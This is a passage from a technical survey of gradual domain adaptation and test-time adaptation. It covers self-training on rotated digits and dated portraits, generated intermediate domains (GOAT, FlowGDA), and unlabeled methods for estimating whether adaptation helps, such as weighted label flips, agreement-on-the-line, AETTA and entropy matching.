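In gradual self-training, regularization remained important even with more data, although in ordinary supervised training it matters less as the number of examples grows. It raised target accuracy from 55.7% to 93.1% with 2,000 digits per domain, and from 55.1% to 87.4% with 20,000.

### Rotating digits and dated portraits

The main experiment compared gradual self-training with three alternatives on Gaussian data, rotated digits and portraits. The Gaussian dataset has two classes in 100 dimensions, whose means and covariances change over ten intermediate domains. The digits are MNIST images rotated by 0 to 5 degrees in the source and by 55 to 60 degrees in the target, and each image appears at only one angle. The portraits are American high school yearbook photographs from 1905 to 1935 in the source and from 1969 to 1973 in the target,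 and the task is to predict gender.

| Method | Gaussian classes | Rotating digits | Portraits |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 47.7% | 31.9% | 75.3% |
| Self-training on the target only | 49.6% | 33.0% | 76.9% |
| Self-training on all unlabeled data together | 92.5% | 38.0% | 78.9% |
| Gradual self-training | 98.8% | 87.9% | 83.8% |

The effect is largest on the digits. The model starts at 31.9% accuracy, so it must misclassify at least half the images of at least four of the ten digits. Direct self-training gains almost nothing from there, while gradual self-training reaches 87.9%. Self-training on the same intermediate images pooled together reaches only 38.0%, so the gain depends on the order in which the model learns from them.

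The gain on the portraits is smaller but more relevant to real shifts, because fashion, cameras and printing changed together and nobody designed the sequence of changes. The comparison is slightly unfair to direct self-training, which had fewer examples than the gradual method used in total. Kumar and colleagues matched the numbers by adding target examples for the other two datasets, but they couldn't produce more portraits from the target years.

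A further experiment shows that the intermediate images themselves must lie between source and target. The source and target digits were the same, but each intermediate domain was a mixture of the two, with the share of target images rising from 5% to 100% in 20 steps. Although consecutive domains differed in only 5% of their images, gradual self-training reached just 33.5% accuracy, about the same as the direct method. No domain contained digits at intermediate rotations, such as 30 degrees, so each new image was still a jump of about 55 degrees, and the earlier steps did not prepare the classifier for it.

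### A bound that adds instead of multiplying

The exponential bound suggests that many steps are dangerous, but in practice a fairly large number often works well. Wang, Li and Zhao (2022), in *Understanding Gradual Domain Adaptation*, proved a bound that grows only linearly. Leaving out constants, logarithms and the terms for statistical confidence, it is

target error ≤ ε₀ + TΔ + T/√n + 1/√(nT)

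where error means average loss and the terms are as follows:

- ε₀ is the error of the source classifier on the source. It enters once and doesn't multiply.
- TΔ is the length of the path, since there are T steps with an average distance of Δ. A detour makes it larger even if source and target stay the same.
- T/√n is the estimation error that builds up because each of the T classifiers learns from only n examples.
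- 1/√(nT) falls as the total number of examples along the path grows.

Wang, Li and Zhao also use a less strict distance, allowing any Wasserstein distance of order 1 or higher. The order-1 version averages how far points move. If 999 points move by 0.01 and one moves by 1, the order-1 distance is about 0.011, while the Wasserstein-infinity distance is 1. They measure distance between joint distributions of inputs and labels, so changing a point's class also adds to the path length.

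However, the bound doesn't show that gradual self-training helps. Its proof starts from the fact that, for any sufficiently smooth classifier, the errors on two domains differ by at most an amount proportional to the distance between them. This also applies to a source classifier that never adapts. The direct distance from source to target is never longer than the path through the intermediate domains, so the proof gives at least as good a guarantee for the unadapted classifier.

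This is because the proof uses the old classifier's outputs as pseudo-labels, which the old classifier already fits perfectly, and assumes that the new classifier matches them on every training example. Hard labels and regularization are meant to prevent such a match. The linear bound is therefore compatible with the examples in which errors double, because the classifier changes in those examples. The bound limits the harm from a long path when self-training changes the classifier little, but it does not explain the large gains on rotated digits.

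### The best number of steps

The bound does contain a trade-off. Suppose the domains lie along the shortest path, so that TΔ always equals the distance D between source and target. Only the last two terms then depend on T. With constants a and c in front of them, the part to minimize is

aT/√n + c/√(nT)

The first part rises with T because each additional classifier adds estimation error. The second falls because each additional domain supplies more data. Setting the derivative to zero gives

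a/√n = c/(2√n T^(3/2)), so T = (c/2a)^(2/3)

If a and c are equal, the best number of steps is 0.63, which is less than one. For ten steps to be best, c would have to be about 63 times a. The logarithms left out above could make c that large. For a three-layer network and 20,000 examples in total, they multiply the last term by about 3,000, but the bound is then far above 100% and so provides no guarantee.

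Wang, Li and Zhao instead fix a limit Δmax on the average step. Their best T is the larger of D/Δmax and a second expression that, without the hidden constants, is also never above 0.63. The rule is then to take the fewest steps that reach the target, which is two for a distance of 2.5 and a limit of 1.25. The rule doesn't determine how large a step is safe, which in the two-cluster example depends on keeping a correct majority.

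Their experiments give more direct evidence that there is a best number of steps. They varied the number of steps, T, and the number of examples per domain, n, on rotated digits, digits with shifted pixel values, portraits and a tabular forest dataset, and averaged 20 runs of each setting. Target error first fell and then rose as they added steps. Part of the initial fall may come from having more data, since each new domain added another n examples.

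### Finding the order

Unlabeled images may come in no particular order, unlike dated portraits. For this case, Chen and Chao (2021) proposed the Intermediate Domain Labeler (IDOL), which takes labeled source data and unlabeled data without a known sequence. *Gradual Domain Adaptation for Graph Learning* (2025) describes IDOL as a coarse-to-fine way of arranging such data into a sequence of domains, on which ordinary gradual self-training can then run. According to Wang, Li and Zhao, this approach performed well without a given order.

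Sorting the images by closeness to the source doesn't by itself prevent classes from being swapped. If the two clusters in the example shift by 4, the lower class ends up at +2, exactly where the upper class was in the source. A method that sorts individual points by their distance from the source data would place these fully shifted points first, and the source classifier would confidently label them "upper". The order has to reflect how far a whole domain has moved, which can't be determined from a single unlabeled point.

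### Generating a path by optimal transport

Sometimes there are no intermediate data to sort. He, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Gradual Domain Adaptation*, proposed a method called GOAT that generates them. It needs labeled source data and unlabeled target data, and it can also use any real intermediate domains that are available. For each pair of neighboring domains, it works as follows:

1. The first two convolutional layers of the network turn the images into features.
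2. An optimal transport algorithm matches the features of one domain to those of the next so that the total cost of moving them is as small as possible.
3. For each matched pair, the method places new points at equal intervals on the straight line between them. The points at the same fraction of the way form one generated domain.
4. Gradual self-training adapts the remaining layers, one domain at a time.

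The lines are straight because a direct path minimizes TΔ in the linear bound. The table compares accuracy with no generated domains to accuracy with four in every gap. The digits in the first row are rotated by 45 degrees, and the forest task predicts the type of tree cover from 54 measurements.

| Dataset | No real intermediate domains: without → with generated ones | Four real intermediate domains: without → with generated ones |
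|---|---|---|
| Rotated digits | 50.3% → 47.5% | 75.5% → 82.7% |
| Digits with shifted pixel values | 40.5% → 79.1% | 77.4% → 91.3% |
| Portraits | 73.3% → 74.2% | 82.0% → 81.8% |
| Forest cover | 63.0% → 66.5% | 67.7% → 69.4% |

The method works best on shifted pixel values, where every image changes by the same constant and a straight line describes the path well. On rotated digits, generated domains help only when real ones are also present. He et al. suggest that a straight line between distant domains doesn't follow a rotation well. On the portraits, real intermediate photographs help far more than generated features.

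The matching step doesn't use target labels, so it can pair a source point with a target point from a different class. When two equally common classes shift in one dimension, minimizing squared distance matches points in order from lowest to highest, so each class is matched to itself even after a shift of 4. But if the upper class grows to 75% of the target, half of the lower source class has to match upper target points. The points generated from these pairs then fill the low-density gap between the classes, where the boundary should be.

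Rotation can swap the classes. Suppose two clusters lie on opposite sides of a circle and the shift rotates both by 120 degrees. Each source cluster is now closer to the other class's target cluster, so matching by smallest total distance assigns every point to the wrong class. A real domain at 60 degrees would prevent this, because each step would be only 60 degrees, and the match changes at 90. This may be another reason real intermediate domains help so much on the digits.

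The theoretical safeguard in He and colleagues' paper is the assumption that a given feature vector has the same class probabilities in every domain. Neither the rotation nor the shift in the two-cluster example satisfies this assumption. If it held exactly, the same classifier would be ideal in every domain, and adaptation would only have to correct for regions where the source had too little data.

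He and colleagues tested their matching method on rotated digits with two real intermediate domains. Because each target image was a rotated source image, they could compare their matches with the true pairs. Optimal transport led to nearly the same accuracy as the true pairs, while random matches brought no clear gain over using the real domains alone. Matching raw pixels or features from deeper layers did much worse.

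### Learning the path as a flow

Flow-based methods learn to transform one distribution into another instead of drawing a separate line for each pair. *Transfer learning via interpolating structures* (2026) describes using normalizing flows, which are invertible networks, to fill in missing intermediate domains.

Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Domain Trajectories with Flow Matching for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, use a flow for a different purpose. Their method, FlowGDA, doesn't fill in missing data. It takes labeled source data and a known sequence of unlabeled domains, and for each neighboring pair it repeats two stages:

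1. With the feature layers frozen, one network learns the direction from features of the current domain to features of the next. A second network learns the direction from source features to the current domain. Both train on points along straight lines between paired features.
2. With these two networks frozen, the feature layers update. Part of the loss moves source features toward the current domain and checks that the original source classifier still gives them their true labels. The distance moved grows from zero to the full displacement.

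The check on source labels is the main protection against swapped classes. Unlike self-training, it uses true labels at every step, so an early mistake doesn't become the next step's training label. But it requires the source data throughout, so it can't be used in the usual test-time setting. It is also indirect, because it checks that source images of dogs are still classified as dogs after they have moved, but no label confirms that the target images they have moved toward are dogs. The loss pairs examples by their position in the batch, so in randomly drawn batches many pairs would combine different classes.

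| Method | Rotated digits | Digits with shifted pixel values | Portraits | Forest cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual self-training | 83.8% | 74.0% | 82.6% | 73.5% |
| GOAT | 86.4% | 91.8% | 83.6% | 69.9% |
| FlowGDA | 97.0% | 99.2% | 87.6% | 76.1% |

Huang, Cao and colleagues report these figures, but the rows aren't fully comparable. The self-training result on rotated digits matches the one from Kumar and colleagues' regularization experiment, which used rotations of up to 60 degrees. The GOAT results match those for the best settings in He and colleagues' tables, where the rotation was 45 degrees. The gain of four to five points on the portraits is probably more informative, because both earlier papers split the photographs the same way.

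An earlier method based on continuous normalizing flows reached 84.6% on the portraits but only 62.6% on rotated digits, so a continuous path doesn't guarantee a good result. Newer self-training methods still depend on small steps between domains. *Self-Training with Dynamic Weighting for Robust Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2025), for example, assumes that neighboring domains are close enough for stable adaptation, and its model labels each new domain and then trains on those labels.

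### When corruption becomes more severe step by step

Corruption severity provides a sequence of intermediate domains, from clean images through levels 1 to 5. Adapting to a stream that rises through these levels is a form of continual test-time adaptation, which Maharana and colleagues define as a setting where the model processes each batch once, receives no signal when the distribution changes, and is never reset to its source parameters. Niu, Wu and colleagues, and Guha Majumdar and Saha, used long streams that were continual but not gradual, because they jumped from one severe corruption to another.

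The experiments on digits and portraits don't settle whether Tent would benefit from a gradual rise. They changed angle, color or date, and they trained on each domain with fixed pseudo-labels. The two-cluster example can at least show when a gradual rise should help. Let each severity level shift both clusters by another 0.5, and let their spread grow at the same time:

- If the spread grows evenly from 0.5 to 1, a direct jump to level 5 leaves only 31% of the lower class on the correct side, and entropy minimization collapses. Adapting at every level keeps the boundary in the valley and ends with an error of 2.3%, the lowest possible.
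- If the spread grows evenly from 0.5 to 2.5, the first three levels go well, but the valley disappears at level 4. Adaptation then raises the error from 18% to 50%. The gradual path only delays the collapse.

Real corruptions often partly resemble the second case, since noise and blur make the classes harder to separate as well as moving the features. Good results at mild severities therefore don't guarantee that further adaptation is safe.

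The speed of adaptation also matters. Tent usually takes one small step per batch, so the boundary may not reach the valley before severity rises again. Suppose each rise shifts the clusters by 1.25, they keep their original tight spread, and adaptation covers half of the remaining distance to the valley between rises. Just after each of the first three shifts, the boundary is 1.25, 1.88 and 2.19 from the midpoint. By the third shift, it has passed the center of the lower cluster, and adaptation starts to move it away from the data. If adaptation covered 80% of the distance instead, the boundary would never be more than 1.56 from the midpoint.

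A gradual stream may help less after normalization recalibration. In the example, subtracting the mean corrects a shift of 2.5 in one jump. A gradual rise could help the entropy step only with changes that recalibration leaves uncorrected, such as a rotation of the line between the classes. A fair test would therefore run both recalibration and Tent on a gradual and an abrupt stream with equal numbers of batches, and compare their accuracy on the same images at severity 5.

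## Judging without labels whether adaptation will help

A gradual stream makes failed adaptation less likely, but it doesn't show whether adaptation has failed. Anyone who runs Tent on unlabeled images still has to decide whether to keep the adapted model or go back to the original. Falling entropy is a poor guide, as Shamsi and colleagues' five runs showed. Several other tests estimate accuracy without target labels, but each relies on an assumption about the shift.

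### Why no unlabeled test can be certain

After a shift of 1.5 in the two-cluster example, entropy minimization lowers the error from 7.9% to 0.003%. Suppose a second target dataset has the same inputs but with the two labels swapped. The updates don't use labels, so the adapted model is the same, but its error on this dataset rises from 92.1% to 99.997%. Any test that uses only the model and the inputs makes the same prediction about whether adaptation will help on both datasets, so it is wrong about one of them.

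Ordinary shifts cause the same problem as swapped labels, which are unlikely in practice. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that the source distribution and the target inputs determine an arbitrary classifier's target accuracy only if they also determine p(y|x), the probability of each label given each target input. Finding the accuracy is therefore as hard as finding the best possible classifier.

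They illustrate this with covariate shift and label shift. Under label shift, the class proportions change but the images within each class stay the same. In a simpler example, a classifier calls every outdoor photograph a dog and every indoor one a cat. In the source, half the animals are dogs, and 90% of dogs and 40% of cats are outdoors, so the error is 25%. In the target, the share of outdoor photographs rises from 65% to 80%, and the unlabeled photographs fit two explanations. If dogs now make up 80% of the animals, the error is 16%. If the share of dogs is unchanged among both outdoor and indoor photographs, the error is 27%.

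The covariate shift assumption settles the question only if the two input distributions are fully known and every target input could also occur in the source. Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* that a learner with only samples can still fail unless the source and target inputs are similar and some available classifier has low error on both. They also describe pairs of tasks that the learner cannot tell apart, where reweighting the source examples to resemble the target greatly improves the result on one task and makes it much worse on the other.

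*When is Test-Time Adaptation Identifiable From Unlabeled Evidence?* (Jhawar and Wang, 2026) applies this reasoning to the choice between adapting a model and leaving it alone. If two equally likely situations produce the same evidence but require different actions, any rule based on that evidence will be wrong at least half the time.

Such ties are more common when the evidence is only a summary of the data, as it often is. Suppose that the mean feature moves from 0 to 1 in the example with tight clusters. If both clusters moved by 1, subtracting the mean lowers the error from 1.1% to 0.003%. If neither cluster moved and the upper class grew to 75% of the data, subtracting the mean raises the error from 0.003% to 1.7%. A histogram of the features would distinguish these two cases.

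The order of the images can matter too, and a test that ignores order can't detect its effect. Jhawar and Wang presented the same CIFAR-100-C images in random and in correlated order, and the order alone could change which of five options, including Tent and no adaptation, was best.

Small batches also limit when mean subtraction helps. Even if the shift is known to be a translation, it must exceed roughly √(m² + s²)/√n, where n is the number of images used to estimate the mean. Below this threshold, noise in the estimate does more harm than the shift. With m = 2, s = 1 and a batch of 64, the threshold is 0.28.

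### Counting confident predictions

Garg and colleagues' own test rests on the assumption that the confidence level that marks errors on the source also marks them on the target. They set a threshold so that the share of source images with confidence below it equals the source error, then use the share of target images below that threshold as the estimated target error. For example, if 24% of source predictions are wrong, they set the threshold so that 24% of source images fall below it. If 50% of target images fall below the same threshold, the estimated target error is 50%.

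Press and colleagues found that the estimate differed from the true accuracy by 0.15 points on ImageNet-Sketch and 0.37 on ImageNet-R, but by 99.9 points on the obfuscated images, which the network confidently misclassifies.

### Counting label flips

Press and colleagues developed a test from their work on clusters. They reasoned that entropy minimization should leave tight clusters mostly unchanged and rearrange loose ones, which tend to go with low accuracy. Many changed predictions ("label flips") would then suggest that accuracy is low. The test works as follows:

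1. The original model classifies 1,000 target images.
2. RDumb, an entropy method that filters its images and periodically resets the model, adapts it for 1,000 steps.
3. The adapted model classifies the same images again.
4. Each image whose prediction has changed adds its initial confidence percentile, cᵢ, to a total called the weighted flips: WF = Σᵢ 1[flip i] cᵢ. Here 1[flip i] is 1 if the prediction for image i changed and 0 otherwise.
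5. A fitted curve turns the total into an accuracy in percent: 0.00036 WF² − 0.32 WF + 75.66.

With no flips, the estimate is 75.66%, about the network's accuracy on clean photographs. If 200 images flip and their average percentile is 0.5, WF is 100 and the estimate is 47%. If their average percentile is 0.9, the estimate drops to 30%. But weighting the flips improves the estimates only slightly, since counting all flips equally raised the average error from 5.75 to 6.27 points.

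The estimate is for the model before adaptation, so the test measures how much the shift has degraded the model but does not directly show whether adaptation has corrected the damage.

The table shows the errors, in percentage points, of three tests for a ResNet-50. COT uses optimal transport to compare the model's outputs on source and target data.

| Target data | Thresholded confidence | COT | Weighted flips |
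|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C | 7.44 | 2.23 | 4.79 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.37 | 2.44 | 1.88 |
| ObjectNet | 9.43 | 10.40 | 2.74 |
| ImageNet-A | 20.51 | 30.38 | 21.61 |
| Obfuscated images | 99.90 | 0.12 | 4.58 |
| Unfamiliar classes (NINCO) | 26.97 | 20.28 | 18.07 |
| Average of 23 datasets | 11.81 | 8.17 | 5.75 |

Weighted flips have the lowest average and worst-case errors, but COT is better on all four collections of corruptions. The error on obfuscated images comes mostly from the curve, which never falls below 4.55% even when accuracy is near zero.

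The worst case is ImageNet-A, where this kind of network gets almost all of the photographs wrong, yet the test estimates an accuracy of about 22%. Many of the wrong predictions must have stayed the same through adaptation, which the test counts as evidence of accuracy.

The two-cluster example shows why this can happen. After shifts of 1.5 and 2.5, adaptation flips the same share of predictions, 7.9%, with almost the same confidence percentiles, so the weighted flips are practically equal. But initial accuracy is 92% after the smaller shift, where every flip corrects an error, and 58% after the larger one, where every flip creates an error. The test therefore relies on flips and accuracy being related in the same way for new shifts as for the datasets used to fit the curve.

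The test did poorly on CIFAR-10, with an average error of 16.64 points even after Press and colleagues refitted the curve. Adaptation changed only zero to five predictions per corrupted dataset, so the test had almost nothing to measure. The refitted curve starts at 77% and would fall below zero after a single flip at the median confidence.

The test doesn't need the training data, but fitting the curve requires labeled datasets on which the model's accuracy varies. The test can use few target images. Press and colleagues got an average error of 5.67 points when they counted flips on 100 images, and 9.40 points when they also limited adaptation to 1,000 images.

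### Agreement between models

If several models learned the same task separately, their disagreements also contain information about accuracy. The agreement of two models is the share of images for which they predict the same class. On many shifts, a straight line relates the models' source accuracy to their target accuracy, after both have passed through Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. Agreement often follows the same line, and measuring it requires no labels. This gives an estimate in three steps:

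1. Measure the agreement of each pair of models on source images and on target images.
2. Fit the line Φ⁻¹(target agreement) = a Φ⁻¹(source agreement) + b.
3. Measure a model's source accuracy with source labels, and use the same line to convert it into a target accuracy.

With a = 0.75 and b = 0, for example, a source accuracy of 95% becomes a target accuracy of 89%.

On some shifts the points don't form a line. *Test-Time Adaptation Induces Stronger Accuracy and Agreement-on-the-Line* (Kim, Sun and colleagues, 2023) found that adaptation often restores the line. On CIFAR-10 images with Gaussian noise, the share of variance explained by the line (R²) was at most 0.39 before adaptation and about 1 after Tent, and the error of the accuracy estimates fell from 10.76 to 2.34 percentage points. The table gives the average errors for a slightly different version of the estimate.

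| Target data | Before adaptation | After Tent |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 5.87 | 0.77 |
| CIFAR-100-C | 7.22 | 0.88 |
| ImageNet-C | 5.95 | 4.57 |
| Camelyon17 (tissue patches) | 13.46 | 2.27 |
| iWildCam (wildlife cameras) | 2.82 | 2.96 |

Kim and colleagues trace this to the features. For two Gaussian classes and linear classifiers, the accuracy line is exact if the shift only rescales the class means and covariances. On the noisy CIFAR-10 images, the cosine similarity between source and target class means rose from 0.69 without adaptation to 0.988 after normalization recalibration and 0.990 after Tent, so recalibration accounts for nearly all of the increase.

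The line can be tight even when adaptation fails. On ImageNet-C with shot noise, it remained tight even though a gap of about 40 points between source and target accuracy persisted after adaptation. The test is therefore useful for recognizing failures as well as successes.

Source accuracy can also help to choose settings. Kim and colleagues compared versions of Tent that differed in learning rate, batch size and similar settings, and picked the one with the highest source accuracy. On average, its target accuracy was within about 4 points of the best available on ImageNet-C and within 1 point on Camelyon17. Choosing by entropy fell short by 16 and 32 points, respectively. But when only the learning rate varied on ImageNet-C, choosing by source accuracy fell short by 9.7 points.

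The test assumes that models don't share too many mistakes. If fog led every model to predict "geyser", they would agree and the estimate would be too high. The test also requires several trained models and some labeled source images, though 5% of the source data worked nearly as well as all of it. The linear trends were weaker for networks without batch normalization and for a method that adapts only the last layer.

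*AETTA* (Lee, Chottananurak and colleagues, 2024) estimates the adapted model's error without labels, source data or extra models. It compares the model with copies of itself in which dropout has randomly switched off some units. Suppose 80% of the copies call a photograph a dog and 20% a cat. Two random copies disagree with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.32. If such photographs are dogs 80% of the time and cats the rest, a random copy is also wrong with probability 0.32. The disagreement rate then equals the error rate, provided that the votes are calibrated in this sense and the copies behave like independently trained models.

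A collapsed model violates the calibration assumption because its copies give the same wrong answer. AETTA therefore multiplies the disagreement by (E/E_max)⁻³, where E is the entropy of the average prediction in a batch and E_max is its highest possible value. If E is 80% of E_max, the estimated error roughly doubles. Because skewed class predictions raise the estimate, a stream that really is unbalanced would raise it too.

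Across six adaptation methods, AETTA's accuracy estimates were off by an average of 5.05 points on CIFAR-10-C, 8.63 on CIFAR-100-C and 9.55 on ImageNet-C. Unlike weighted flips, AETTA estimates the adapted model's accuracy, so it can trigger a reset. Lee and colleagues reset the model when its estimated accuracy fell suddenly or several times in a row, which improved accuracy by 11.7 points in their case study.

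### Matching entropies instead of minimizing them

Bar and colleagues' entropy-matching method, POEM, combines a test for shift with a rule for adaptation. It first records the entropies of the original model's predictions on unlabeled source images. It then converts each target entropy to its percentile u in that source distribution. Without a shift, u is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1.

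POEM tests this by betting imaginary money. It starts with a wealth of 1 and multiplies it after each image by 1 + ε(u − 0.5). It must choose ε, between −2 and 2, before seeing the image. If there is no shift, the wealth has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100. If ε = 1 and u = 0.9 for 14 images in a row, the wealth would reach 111, which is strong evidence that the entropies have changed.

The same ε sets the size of the correction. POEM moves each prediction's entropy from percentile u toward percentile

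Q(u) = εu²/2 + (1 − ε/2)u

With ε = 1, an entropy at the 80th percentile gets a target at the 72nd. Without a shift, ε stays near zero, Q(u) nearly equals u, and the model barely changes.

Entropy matching can also raise entropy, which is how it restored the best boundary in Bar and colleagues' example with overlapping classes.

On unshifted ImageNet photographs, all the tested methods kept roughly the original accuracy, but POEM changed the parameters and calibration least. On ImageNet-C at severity 5, adapting on one image at a time, POEM raised a vision transformer's accuracy from 51.65% to 67.36%, compared with 62.21% for Tent and 64.14% for EATA. For a ResNet-50 with group normalization, POEM's lead over EATA was only 0.27 points. The tested version of POEM also filters out high-entropy images, so matching may not explain all of the gain.

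POEM assumes that a model with the right entropies also has the right boundary. This can fail with the tight clusters, where shifts of 1.5 and 2.5 produce nearly the same entropies, both higher than in the source. Matching the source entropies would lower them and push the boundary away from the lower cluster's center, which is the wrong direction after the larger shift. Bar and colleagues also warn that a change in class proportions could trigger unnecessary adaptation.

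### What the tests reveal about the two conditions

| Test | Evidence about clusters | Evidence about a correct majority | Extra data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholded confidence | None directly | Only if wrong predictions are less confident | Labeled source images |
| Weighted flips | Indirect, since loose clusters produce more flips | None, since a flip can correct or create an error | Labeled datasets to fit the curve |
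| Agreement between trained models | Indirect, through a tight line | Only if the models don't share the same errors | Several models and labeled source images |
| Dropout disagreement (AETTA) | None directly | Only if the copies' votes are calibrated | None |
| Entropy matching | Indirect, since more points near the boundary raise entropy | None | Unlabeled source images |

Unlabeled data can contain direct evidence of clusters, such as a gap in the distribution of features. But they can't show which class a cluster belongs to, so every test of whether the model classifies most of a cluster correctly depends on an assumption about confidence or about how models make mistakes.

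A few target labels can replace that assumption. In the two-cluster example, 84% of the lower cluster is on the correct side after a shift of 1.5, and 84% is on the wrong side after a shift of 2.5. In either case, labels for five randomly chosen points from that cluster would correctly show which side most of it is on about 97% of the time. *When Should We Intervene at Test Time?* (2026) introduces PORTAL, a similar method that uses a small number of target labels to choose among the predictions of several adaptation methods. It groups images by the classes those methods predict and estimates the class probabilities within each group, so one label can inform the choice for many similar images.
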